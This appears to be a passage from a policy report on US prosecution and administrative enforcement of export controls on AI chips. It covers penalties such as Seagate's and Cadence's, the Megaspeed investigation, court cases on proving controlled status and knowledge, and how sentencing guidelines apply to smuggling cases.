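Sellers rarely write down that they know a sale is illegal, so investigators rely on warning signs. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", such as a buyer whose business has no use for the product, a buyer who won't explain what it is for, or a freight company named as the final customer. The export rules define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials may infer from a person's conscious disregard of the facts. In an administrative case, an unexplained red flag can therefore count as knowledge.

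Some licence requirements apply only if the seller knows certain facts. Under the November 2026 limit on data centres, for example, a supplier who ignored obvious signs of excess computing power counts as knowing about it.

A prosecutor has to prove more than an administrative agency does. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Failing to ask a sensible question is not enough. One red flag suggests carelessness, but several, followed by an instruction not to ask the customer, can persuade a jury that the avoidance was deliberate.

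In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and began treating a significant minority stake held by a listed firm as a red flag. Six weeks later BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register. A prosecutor relying on a minority stake has to check whether the rule was in force on the day of the sale.

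Prosecutors can avoid the "wilfully" standard by using the general smuggling statute, 18 U.S.C. 554. It covers anyone who "fraudulently or knowingly" sends goods out of the United States contrary to any law or regulation, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Read literally, it applies to a person who knowingly ships the goods without knowing that the law forbids it. Judges often tell juries that the defendant must have known the export was unlawful, though, so the statute differs less from ECRA than the wording suggests. It also covers goods only as they leave the United States, so it is a poor fit for a Malaysian company that forwards a server to China a year later. Prosecutors use the two statutes together, as in the Texas case described in the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, where they charged both a smuggling conspiracy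 and an ECRA conspiracy.

### Seagate and Cadence

A large violation can be handled administratively, as in the case of Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives. In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to certain foreign-made products sold to Huawei. Seagate's two competitors stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate announced that it would continue and became Huawei's only source of hard drives. Over the next 13 months it sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) reports 429 violations.

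Before it settled, Seagate argued that its drives were not subject to the rules. This did not work against BIS, because a mistake about the law is not a defence to an administrative charge. It would have been a serious obstacle to a criminal prosecution, because a company that knows its sales are illegal is unlikely to announce them publicly.

The penalty was about 27 per cent of the value of the sales, and the statutory maximum was some $2.2 billion. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. If a penalty is exactly twice the profit, illegal sales are still profitable on average when the chance of punishment is below one half. AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* reports that the fine was payable in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years. At 5 per cent interest, those instalments were worth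 about $264 million on the day of the settlement. BIS also imposed a suspended five-year ban on Seagate's exports, which would take effect if the company broke the terms.

Cadence, a California company that makes tools for designing chips, had no such legal argument. In February 2015 the United States put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because of its military supercomputers. Cadence's export control officer emailed staff that day to say that sales to the university now needed a licence. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary went on supplying the university under another name, and its head of sales warned colleagues not to use the real name in English because the subject was "too sensitive". The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* relies on these messages. Staff in China had hidden the customer's identity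 from the company's compliance officers, but Cadence still pleaded guilty because a company is generally responsible for what its employees do on its behalf.

The two agencies described the same sales differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed only "knowledge or reason to know" who the customer was. Its *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) cites equipment installed on the university's campus and staff whom the university shared with the supposed customer. Those facts prove who the buyer was. The emails also prove that people at Cadence knew the sales were illegal.

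Cadence's criminal penalty was $117.8 million, made up of a fine and forfeiture. The fine was $72.5 million, which is twice the $45.3 million value of Cadence's sales, less a 20 per cent discount for partial cooperation. Cadence also forfeited the $45.3 million. BIS imposed another $95 million, but the DOJ and BIS each gave credit for payments to the other. According to Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues in *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, the net total was $140.6 million.

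Two cases from 2026 show how far the administrative penalty can vary on its own:

| Company | Illegal sales | BIS penalty | Penalty as share of sales | Justice Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $1,105 million | $300 million | 27% | No part in the settlement |
| Cadence (2025) | $45.3 million | $95 million | 210% | Guilty plea |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | Closed its inquiry |
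| Bosch (2026) | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% | Agreement to give up some profits |

Bosch, the German engineering company, reported its own violation. Its penalty was exactly half the value of its sales, the starting point in BIS's penalty guidelines for a self-reported violation that is not egregious. Applied Materials paid the statutory maximum. BIS alleged that the company's staff had discussed the risk of losing a Chinese customer if they waited for a licence decision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty*. Prosecutors still took no action, so embarrassing evidence is not always enough for a criminal case.

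### What changes when a breach becomes a crime

BIS agents have most of the powers of detectives. Under ECRA they can inspect and seize goods, demand records, carry out search warrants and make arrests. They can also lease premises and set up companies that trade like real ones for undercover operations. Agents can use these powers in any enforcement of the Act, but the powers are most useful when prosecutors are involved, because a search warrant requires probable cause that there is evidence of a crime.

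A criminal inquiry also involves a grand jury, a panel of citizens that examines evidence in secret before an indictment. Prosecutors generally can't pass the evidence it collects to BIS for an administrative case without a judge's permission. Officials in a civil proceeding can often hold an individual's silence against them, but a jury in a criminal trial can't.

Criminal cases tend to take longer than administrative ones. Seagate settled its administrative case 19 months after its last illegal sale in September 2021. Cadence's plea came almost four and a half years after its last transfer in February 2021, and by then the company had agreed to suspend the time limit for prosecution.

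Delay does more harm if the trade continues in the meantime, and that is the worry about the Singapore company Megaspeed. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company's premises alongside Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

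The joint statement does not explain why the case changed hands. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asked the BIS investigators for a meeting and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed him to contact them, according to a *New York Times* account summarised in NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. The investigators refused, and Kessler told them to follow the rules. Officials worried that the contact could compromise the inquiry, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to stop work and hand the case over. Nothing published so far establishes that Nvidia asked for the transfer or gained from it.

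International Business Times UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang* reports that some officials thought the handover had delayed efforts to stop shipments. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites *Times* reporting that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission. Megaspeed says inspections by American and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia found no violations. Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by the end of November 2026.

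Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List could have stopped lawful sales to it while prosecutors worked, since a listing requires neither a conviction nor proof of a violation. Other agencies had proposed listing it. El País' *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had pushed for a listing for months but that Commerce had the final say. Formally, the committee that decides on listings does so by majority vote, so Commerce's control probably comes from running the process. Megaspeed was listed 17 months after the inspection.

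Prosecutors sometimes have good reason to want such a delay, because a public listing warns the suspects. But this target already knew about the inquiry, since federal agents had visited its offices and questioned its chief executive. Diplomacy may also explain the delay. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025, and that the administration had held off on listing more than 100 other companies to avoid tension with Beijing.

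Secrecy also affects companies that have done nothing wrong. Officials seldom discuss an open investigation, and the statement on Megaspeed was an exception. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns chip distributors that the government may examine their sales through a supplier's records before contacting them, and that a supplier can cut them off without any official notice. It also predicts that suppliers will demand more paperwork about end users. A large cloud company can provide that in a day, but a small Malaysian buyer with a lawful project may find that nobody will sell to it, and it has no government decision to appeal.

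A company that finds an old violation must also decide whether to report it. In administrative enforcement, the incentive to report is clear, as the Bosch settlement shows. But if anyone involved knew the sale was illegal, the report gives prosecutors a written account of a crime. The Justice Department offers leniency to companies that come forward, but in Cadence's case it looked for disclosure to its own National Security Division, so telling BIS alone may not be enough to qualify. Lawyers will therefore want to read the emails before the company reports anything, which can take months. The decision is hardest for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies between May 2025 and May 2026, when BIS had left it unclear which rules it was enforcing.

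### Does the threat of punishment work?

Daniel Nagin of Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the evidence on deterrence in 2013 and concluded that the chance of being caught matters much more than the length of the sentence, and that making long sentences longer adds little. A chip broker who faces a 5 per cent chance of a five-year sentence can expect three months in prison on average. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of being caught raises that average to six months, but on Nagin's reading, doubling the chance of being caught is likely to deter far more brokers.

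Most of this research concerns street crime. A broker who plans a shipment for weeks and weighs the profit against the risk might pay more attention to sentence length than a car thief does. There is less research on companies. A 2016 review of corporate crime studies by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found that punishment alone had little consistent effect, and that combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties and advice, worked better.

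The best evidence on inspections comes from other fields. California chooses some workplaces at random for safety inspections, and in 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared them with similar workplaces that were not selected. Injuries fell by about 9 per cent at the inspected sites. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the private auditors who check factories for pollution. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported false readings just under the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their work, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less.

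That second result bears directly on export settlements. Seagate had to undergo three audits, one by an outside consultant that Seagate chose. BIS could instead choose the auditor and have the company pay for the audit through a fund.

A smuggler is harder to inspect than a factory because he can move the goods. BIS also has few people to send. In 2024 one export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The whole bureau had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of $191 million, which Congress raised to about $235 million for 2026. The Applied Materials penalty was larger than that, but penalties go to the Treasury and do not pay for inspectors. If an additional officer costs $300,000 a year and can make 30 visits, $30 million would pay for 3,000 more inspections annually. In recent years BIS has made between 1,000 and 2,000 a year across all controlled products.

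In February 2026 David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the government was increasing its work against chip smuggling (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The Department of Justice reports seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025, and an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. That rise is hard to accept if it refers to total penalties. BIS fined Seagate $300 million under Biden, so the new total would have to be at least $5.4 billion. The four largest settlements announced between January 2025 and June 2026 that appear above or in BIS news releases come to less than $400 million. The department's statement gives no method, and the figure may refer to a typical penalty or leave Seagate out.

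### Where prosecution helps, and where it doesn't

When he announced charges over servers worth billions of dollars, Jay Clayton, the federal prosecutor in Manhattan, argued that without swift action "the law is meaningless" (Department of Justice). The IRS's *Trade Fraud Task Force surpasses $1 billion in recoveries and charged losses* (2026) quotes a senior Justice Department official who made a related complaint about customs fraud, that offenders had come to see violations as a "cost of doing business". The figures in the Seagate penalty support that complaint. Unlike a company's fine, an executive's prison sentence can't be passed on to shareholders.

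Fines work even less well against small brokers. A shell company with no assets can ignore a penalty of twice the transaction value, and its owner can register another company before BIS lists the old one. Arrest is the only sanction likely to matter to these brokers, provided they enter the United States or a country willing to extradite them. A criminal case is also harder to trade away in talks with Beijing than an Entity List entry, although prosecutors and BIS answer to the same president.

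Prosecution does little against sellers who thought they were acting lawfully, who may account for more chips than smugglers do. Sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries are the main example, and hardly any could support a criminal charge without evidence like Cadence's emails. BIS's two-page clarification in May 2026 probably did more to stop such sales than any indictment could have, and it would have done more if BIS had issued it a year earlier.

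The smaller settlements in 2026 support the same conclusion. Almost all concerned sales to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which Kharon notes had been on the Entity List since 2020. Exyte, a German engineering group, paid $1.5 million over its Chinese subsidiary's dealings with SMIC. These companies could have looked up the customer's name on a public list. They needed better internal checks and a real chance that someone would inspect their records, and a modest fine can bring about both.

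Prosecutors should therefore concentrate on people who hid what they were doing, and BIS should keep its administrative powers available while prosecutors pursue those cases. Congress could require Commerce to decide within 60 days of an overseas inspection whether to restrict the company, with an extension only if a prosecutor explains in writing why restricting it would damage the case. For Megaspeed, that deadline would have fallen in August 2025, with about six months of the reported chip shipments still to come. A deadline 60 days after the handover to the Justice Department late that year would have fallen after most of those chips had arrived.

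## Proving a chip-smuggling case

To convict someone of smuggling AI chips, a prosecutor must prove which chips the defendant shipped, that those chips needed a licence on the day they left, where they were going, and that the defendant knew the sale was illegal. A judge then chooses a sentence using a guideline that does not depend on the number or speed of the chips.

Prosecutors can easily prove what the goods are if agents have seized them, because each board has its model name and serial number on it. This is harder if someone has changed the labels. In May 2025 an undercover agent in a New Jersey warehouse watched workers replace the Nvidia labels on AI chips with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that doesn't exist, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Agents seized the goods the next day. If the chips had already reached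 China, prosecutors would have needed the supplier's invoices and Nvidia's serial-number records to show what was in the boxes.

Matching the goods to a legal definition has caused prosecutors more trouble, though so far only in cases about other exports.

### The rifle scopes that no rule named

Doli Pulungan, an Indonesian citizen, tried in 2007 to buy 100 Leupold Mark 4 CQ/T rifle scopes and send them to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. American arms rules required a licence to export rifle scopes "manufactured to military specifications" but named no models. The State Department office that administers the rules had decided that this scope qualified and had told the maker so in 2003, but it had never published the decision.

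Before the trial, the Western District of Wisconsin (2008) ruled that Pulungan could dispute only whether officials had actually designated the scope. The judge thought the officials' reasons were as irrelevant to his defence as the reasons for banning cocaine are to a drug dealer's. At the trial, an official from that office told the jury about the decision but wouldn't say what the military specifications were or how the scope met them. The prosecutor did not produce the decision itself. The judge told the jury to treat the scope as covered.

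In *USA v. Doli Pulungan* (2009), the Seventh Circuit used the cocaine comparison against the prosecution. A prosecutor in a drug case has to prove that the powder is cocaine, so the prosecutor here had to prove that the Mark 4 scope was made to military specifications. The arms statute stops courts from reviewing designations made "in regulations", so if the published rule had named the Mark 4, the jury would only have had to decide whether Pulungan tried to export that model. But an official's unpublished decision is not a regulation, and Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that using one to convict people was a tactic "usually associated with totalitarian régimes".

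The court reversed Pulungan's conviction and 48-month prison sentence on the narrower ground that he hadn't known the scope needed a licence. Its remarks about proof weren't strictly necessary to that result, so another court could decline to follow them.

The limit in 3A090 avoids most of this problem because BIS has published both the number and the formula. The jury decides only whether the chip reaches 4,800, not whether that is a sensible limit. The problem could return with controls outside the published entry, such as the April 2025 letter to Nvidia that restricted the H20. A prosecutor who relied on that letter against a reseller who never received it would have a weaker case than the prosecutor in Pulungan's, because the published rules did not cover the chip.

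### A classification made after the export

Zhen Zhou Wu founded Chitron, a company in Shenzhen that bought American electronic parts for Chinese customers. His former wife, Yufeng Wei, ran its office in Massachusetts, which shipped the parts through Hong Kong. A jury convicted them of exporting two kinds of parts without licences. In *US v. Wu* (2013), the First Circuit upheld the convictions for one kind and threw out those for the other.

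The convictions that failed concerned phase shifters, small microchips that adjust the timing of radio waves. The arms list covered electronic parts "specifically designed or modified" for certain military equipment, except parts in normal commercial use. In 2002 the Commerce Department classified these phase shifters as dual-use goods, outside the arms list. In 2003 Defense Department officials told the manufacturer orally that they belonged on it. Chitron exported two models in June 2006. The State Department did not rule on one until December 2007. It never ruled on the other, but certified to the court before the trial that the arms list covered it.

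The trial judge told the jury not to question those determinations. The First Circuit held that this instruction took away the defendants' right to have a jury decide every element of the crime. Jurors should have decided for themselves whether the parts met the definition under the rules in force on the day of export. The court distinguished two older cases in which juries had to accept an official designation, because in both cases officials had made the designation before the defendant acted.

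The surviving convictions concerned converters, which turn digital signals into analogue ones or the reverse. The Commerce Department's control list covered converters rated to work between −55 and 125 degrees Celsius. For one model, the manufacturer's published ordering information gave exactly that range. A Commerce Department expert showed the jury, step by step, how to compare a part with the list, and prosecutors summarised the results for the other parts in a chart. The judge gave much the same faulty instruction here, but the appeals court found it harmless because nobody had disputed the ratings and the defendants had never argued that the converters couldn't work at those temperatures.

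As with the temperature rating, the prosecutor compares the manufacturer's figure for total processing performance (TPP) with the threshold in the control list, and the jury doesn't have to decide what the chip is for.

The *Wu* decision also requires prosecutors to use the version of the entry in force on the day of each shipment. 3A090 did not cover the A800 in March 2023 but did by December, so a charge covering "A800s exported in 2023" would mix lawful and unlawful shipments. BIS's later explanations of an entry raise the same difficulty. If BIS decided after an arrest that a chip's base dies don't count towards its area, an official could tell the jury so, but the jury would not have to agree.

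### Evidence that would prove a TPP

For an H100 or H200, the maker's datasheet and one good witness should be enough. The witness has to show the jury how the advertised speed gives a TPP of 15,832, and explain why sparsity doesn't count. Someone from Nvidia can confirm that the datasheet is genuine and covers the model on the invoice. Even if a defence expert used the lowest figure available, for the slot version of the H100 at its base clock speed, the TPP would still be about 7,900.

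Performance density is harder to prove, because a maker may consider its die area a trade secret. In Pulungan's case, the Seventh Circuit suggested that the special procedure for classified information was a compromise between a public trial and total secrecy, but neither side had asked for it. For commercial secrets, a judge can limit who sees the evidence, though the jury still has to see some of it.

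An agency certificate is useful mainly if it predates the sale. A classification that BIS sent the seller beforehand helps prove what the chip is and is strong evidence that the seller knew. A certificate written for the trial is weak evidence and may not be admissible by itself. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used a laboratory's certificates to prove that a powder was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the defendant had the right to question the analysts in court, and the same rule would presumably apply to a BIS engineer who calculated a chip's TPP for the prosecution.

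A laboratory test adds little to the calculation, but it can show that a seized board is a genuine H200 and not a cheaper card with a false label. This matters if the defendant says the goods were fakes.

Two careful experts can disagree about a chip close to the limit. The First Circuit compared this to two police officers who get different measurements of a shotgun barrel and disagree about whether it meets the legal minimum of 18 inches. The disagreement gives jurors a reason to doubt the prosecution's case, but it does not make the law too vague to enforce.

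### Where the chips went and what the seller knew

Wu and Wei argued that prosecutors had not proved that the converters reached mainland China, but there was plenty of circumstantial evidence that they had. Wu had sales spreadsheets listing customers' Chinese addresses, three employees testified that the Hong Kong office forwarded parts to Shenzhen, and a document on Wei's computer gave the share of mainland customers as 99 per cent. Wu had also told a manager that the export laws didn't apply because Chitron shipped to Hong Kong, but they did apply, because he always meant the goods to go on to the mainland.

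In the AI chip cases so far, whether a sale was a crime has usually depended on the destination. When Greg Lui, a California dealer, allegedly shipped servers to Malaysia and Singapore, sellers generally needed no licence for either country. Most such sales now need one, so a prosecutor can prove an unlicensed export without tracing the servers to China, but must still show that the seller knew the sale to Malaysia or Singapore was unlawful.

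Chitron's suppliers helped to prove knowledge because they had warned in their price quotations that the phase shifters fell under the arms list and might need government approval. Wu told staff that the key was to avoid giving suppliers information about the end user. When a manager proposed a system for complying with the export laws, Wu told him he was overreacting, and later said, "I'm not afraid to go to jail. Are you?"

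Pulungan had lied too, about how many scopes he wanted and where they were going, and had offered $1,000 for scopes that retailers sold for $700. But his notes were about the arms embargo that he wrongly thought was still in force, not about a licence. The prosecutor also relied on a dealer's web page that said the dealer could not export the scope. The Seventh Circuit was not persuaded, and pointed out that Amazon had a similar notice on its page for a chocolate bar.

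A chip reseller could offer a similar explanation. Nvidia refuses to sell to some customers and now requires others to report where their chips are, so a reseller may hide a Chinese buyer for fear of losing his supply. Messages about avoiding questions from Nvidia are weaker evidence of wilfulness than messages about avoiding a licence.

### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

| Case | Chips | Value | Dates of alleged conduct | Main charges | Stage reported |
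|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California: Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang | Nvidia AI chips, including H100s | Tens of millions of dollars | October 2022 to July 2025 | Violating ECRA | Arrested August 2025; probably one sentence, June 2026 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida: Ho, Li, Chen and Raymond | 400 A100s, 50 H200s, and H100 machines | $3.89 million in wire transfers | From 2023 | Smuggling, conspiracy, money laundering | Charged November 2025 |
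| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas: Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | H100, H200 | $160.8 million bought or ordered | October 2024 to May 2025 | Smuggling, false export information | Both pleaded guilty |
| Operation Gatekeeper: Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan | Nvidia chips, some relabelled | Over $30 million seized | 2025 | Conspiracy charges | Arrested late 2025 |
| Super Micro: Liaw, Chang and Sun | H100, H200, B200 | $2.5 billion sold to one buyer, at least $510 million traced to China | From about October 2023 | ECRA, smuggling and fraud conspiracies | Liaw awaiting trial, Chang a fugitive, Sun pleaded guilty |
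| Earthmade Computer, California: Greg Lui | A100, H100 | Over $300 million | 2023 to 2024 | ECRA conspiracy, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy | Arrested October 2026 |

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, puts the total for four of these cases at $974 million. This is only a rough guide, because it combines the value of servers, of chips that agents stopped and, for the Florida case, money received by wire.

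The phones were the important evidence in the ALX case. Prosecutors quoted by PC Gamer said the phones held messages about sending export-controlled chips to China through Malaysia "to evade U.S. export laws". Such messages make it hard for a defendant to claim that he misunderstood the rules.

Despite its name, the Florida company Janford Realtor had completed no property deals, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). It allegedly bought chips and sent them on with false contracts and shipping papers. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the 50 H200s reached China, but Dennis reports that agents stopped them. Whichever account is right, ECRA punishes an attempted export as severely as a completed one.

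Operation Gatekeeper produced the first convictions. Hsu's company in Texas had been inactive for ten years when he began ordering chips from a supplier in North Carolina in October 2024. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that he described them in shipping documents as adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers. About $50 million worth got through. Hsu had acknowledged in the supplier's paperwork that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence, which proved that he knew this. KEDT calls one of his offences "unlawful export of information", probably a mistake for the federal offence of filing false export information. The judge set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

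Prosecutors also describe the roles of the other two Gatekeeper defendants, Gong and Yuan. They say that Gong hired the workers who attached the SANDKYAN labels, and that Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company with a Beijing owner, helped recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and told them not to reveal that the goods were going to China.

The Super Micro case is by far the largest. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the buyer was based in Thailand and that servers went to Alibaba, which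 denies receiving them. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China, a figure that covers only a few weeks in April and May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

The alleged cover-up involved two inspections. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say the machines on display were non-working dummies. In December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. EconoTimes reports that Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

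Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, so no jury heard the case, though some reports described him as "convicted". *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, lists four counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, conspiracy to smuggle, conspiracy to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. *A recunoscut totul în fața judecătorilor* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian report, dates the plea to 8 October. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but he must have entered the plea earlier, because Reuters had reported it more than a month before then. The agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, so he could be an important witness against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. The judge is due to sentence Sun in September 2027.

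The case against Lui rests on ordinary business records. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 servers with H100s, at about $7.6 million, and a packing list showing that they went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. A co-conspirator then allegedly emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China. The email would prove that the servers ended up in China. To prove that Lui intended them to go there when they left California, prosecutors will probably rely on the false end-user documents he allegedly gave manufacturers. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that prosecutors also accuse him of knowing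 that the chips were export-controlled.

### Whether anyone disputed the threshold

No defendant in these cases is reported to have argued that the chips fell below the limits in 3A090. The evidence is about false customers, labels and descriptions of the goods.

Smugglers' customers want the best chips they can get, and those are far above the limit. The H100 and H200 have 3.3 times the TPP that 3A090 requires, and the B200 has about eight times. The A100 is the only chip in the table that a defence expert could try to argue is below the limit. Its TPP of 4,992 is 4 per cent above the limit, and its density is about 6.0, against a limit of 5.92. An expert who used its base clock speed would get figures below both limits. But the A100 would then fall into the lower tier of 3A090, where a seller still has to notify BIS before shipping to China. The argument would probably not help people accused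 of sending 400 A100s abroad through a sham estate agent, because they are unlikely to have notified BIS.

The threshold also matters less when the charge is conspiracy. The First Circuit threw out Wu and Wei's convictions for exporting phase shifters but upheld their conspiracy conviction. It reasoned that people can conspire to sell cocaine even if the powder turns out to be harmless, so they can conspire to export controlled parts even if the parts are not on the list. The main charges against Liaw, Chang and Lui, and three of the four counts that Sun admitted, are for conspiracy. On the First Circuit's reasoning, a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendants agreed to send controlled chips to China without a licence, but would not strictly have to prove the chips' TPP.

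Prosecutors may also avoid disputes over a chip's performance by using the smuggling statute, because they can argue that the laws it enforces include the rules against false export declarations. Wu and Wei's convictions over their shipping forms were upheld without any dispute about what the parts could do. Wei had listed Hong Kong as the final destination of goods bound for the mainland. She argued that a government leaflet had misled her, but the court held that the regulation determined whether the form was false, and that the leaflet was relevant only to whether she believed it was true. A chip exporter who relied on one of BIS's published answers could expect the same treatment.

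These cases don't show that a vaguer definition would work as well. Prosecutors choose cases they expect to win, and a guilty plea doesn't test the evidence. Liaw's trial could be different. The government has also had a setback in one of the five cases, where EconoTimes notes that a ruling excluded key evidence. More importantly, nobody disputes 3A090, probably in large part because it is exact. If the charge were that a chip was "substantially similar" to a listed one, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would allow, the jury would have to classify the chip, as an earlier jury had to classify the phase shifters. Officials might disagree, as they did in 2002 and 2003, and a ruling made after the sale wouldn't bind anyone.

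A list of models would make trials even simpler. The Seventh Circuit suggested that the State Department add every scope it had tested to the regulation, after the words "including but not limited to". The First Circuit observed that a proposed list of specific parts would save prosecutors from proving the status of phase shifters again in every case. BIS could add a note to 3A090 naming the H100, H200, B200 and other common chips, and keep the formula for the rest. A jury would then only have to check whether the chip's name was on the list, and a dealer whose invoice showed that name would find it harder to say he didn't know the chip was controlled.

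Exact numbers are still essential for chips near the limit, but so far this has concerned chipmakers rather than smugglers. Nvidia had to know whether it could legally sell the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. Hsu's H200s were clearly over the limit, so he did not need to work this out.

### What the sentencing guideline counts

Judges start from section 2M5.1 of the federal sentencing guidelines when sentencing someone for evading export controls. The section assigns the offence a level, and a table converts the level into a range of months in prison. Offences that evaded "national security controls" or controls on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons start at level 26. Most others start at 14. The ranges below are for a defendant with little or no criminal record.

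| | Starting at level 26 | Starting at level 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted at trial, no adjustments | 63 to 78 months | 15 to 21 months |
| Pleaded guilty, with the usual reduction | 46 to 57 months | 10 to 16 months |

Leading a large group or obstructing justice raises the offence level, and helping prosecutors can lower the sentence. But section 2M5.1 has no table for the value of the goods, the number of chips or their computing power. An offence involving the 32 chips that agents stopped in Atlanta in February 2025, on their way from Hsu's business, starts at the same level as one involving 2,107 servers. The commentary has long allowed judges to consider the volume of trade, the degree of planning and the threat to security, so quantity can influence the sentence without changing the range.

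The choice between levels 26 and 14 matters most, and for AI chips it is open to argument because 3A090 controls them mainly for regional stability. In *USA v. Shih* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a similar dispute over microwave chips. Yi-Chi Shih had worked with engineers in China on research for a company that develops military weapons. He argued that the entries for his chips were foreign policy controls because the government had added them to meet treaty commitments, but the court upheld the higher level. The decision helps prosecutors answer the argument that a control made for diplomatic reasons cannot also protect national security. It doesn't decide which level applies when the entry itself gives regional stability as the reason.

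Only one prison sentence in an AI chip case can be compared with these ranges. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national on 12 June 2026 to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The court, nationality and offence match the ALX case, so the defendant was probably Geng or Yang. Judges often add the extra day because federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only if their sentence is longer than a year.

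| Defendant | Offence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Pulungan | Attempt to export 100 rifle scopes | 48 months, reversed on appeal |
| Wu | Phase shifters, converters and false forms | 97 months, sent back for resentencing |
| Wei | Mostly the same, and immigration fraud | 36 months, sent back for resentencing |
| Shih | Microwave chips for China | More than five years (2021) |
| Kiet Mai, Shih's associate | Smuggling, guilty plea | 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine |
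| Defendant in California | AI chip conspiracy | One year and one day (2026) |

(The arms charges against Pulungan, Wu and Wei come under a neighbouring guideline with the same two starting levels. The Justice Department reported the sentences of Shih and Mai.)

If the California defendant pleaded guilty, a sentence of a year and a day falls inside the range that starts from level 14 and is only about a quarter of the minimum in the range that starts from level 26. Either the judge treated the chips as outside "national security controls" or there were strong personal reasons for leniency. Pulungan got a much longer sentence, four years, over scopes for which he would have paid about $100,000, while the ALX case concerned tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

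Money laundering has a separate sentencing guideline, which does count the sum laundered if the defendant took no part in the smuggling. Lui's company allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian firms in 2024. Someone who had only laundered that sum would face a sentencing range starting above ten years. If a jury convicted Lui of both smuggling and laundering, the court would start from the export guideline, at level 26 or perhaps 14.

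## When the transfer happens in another country

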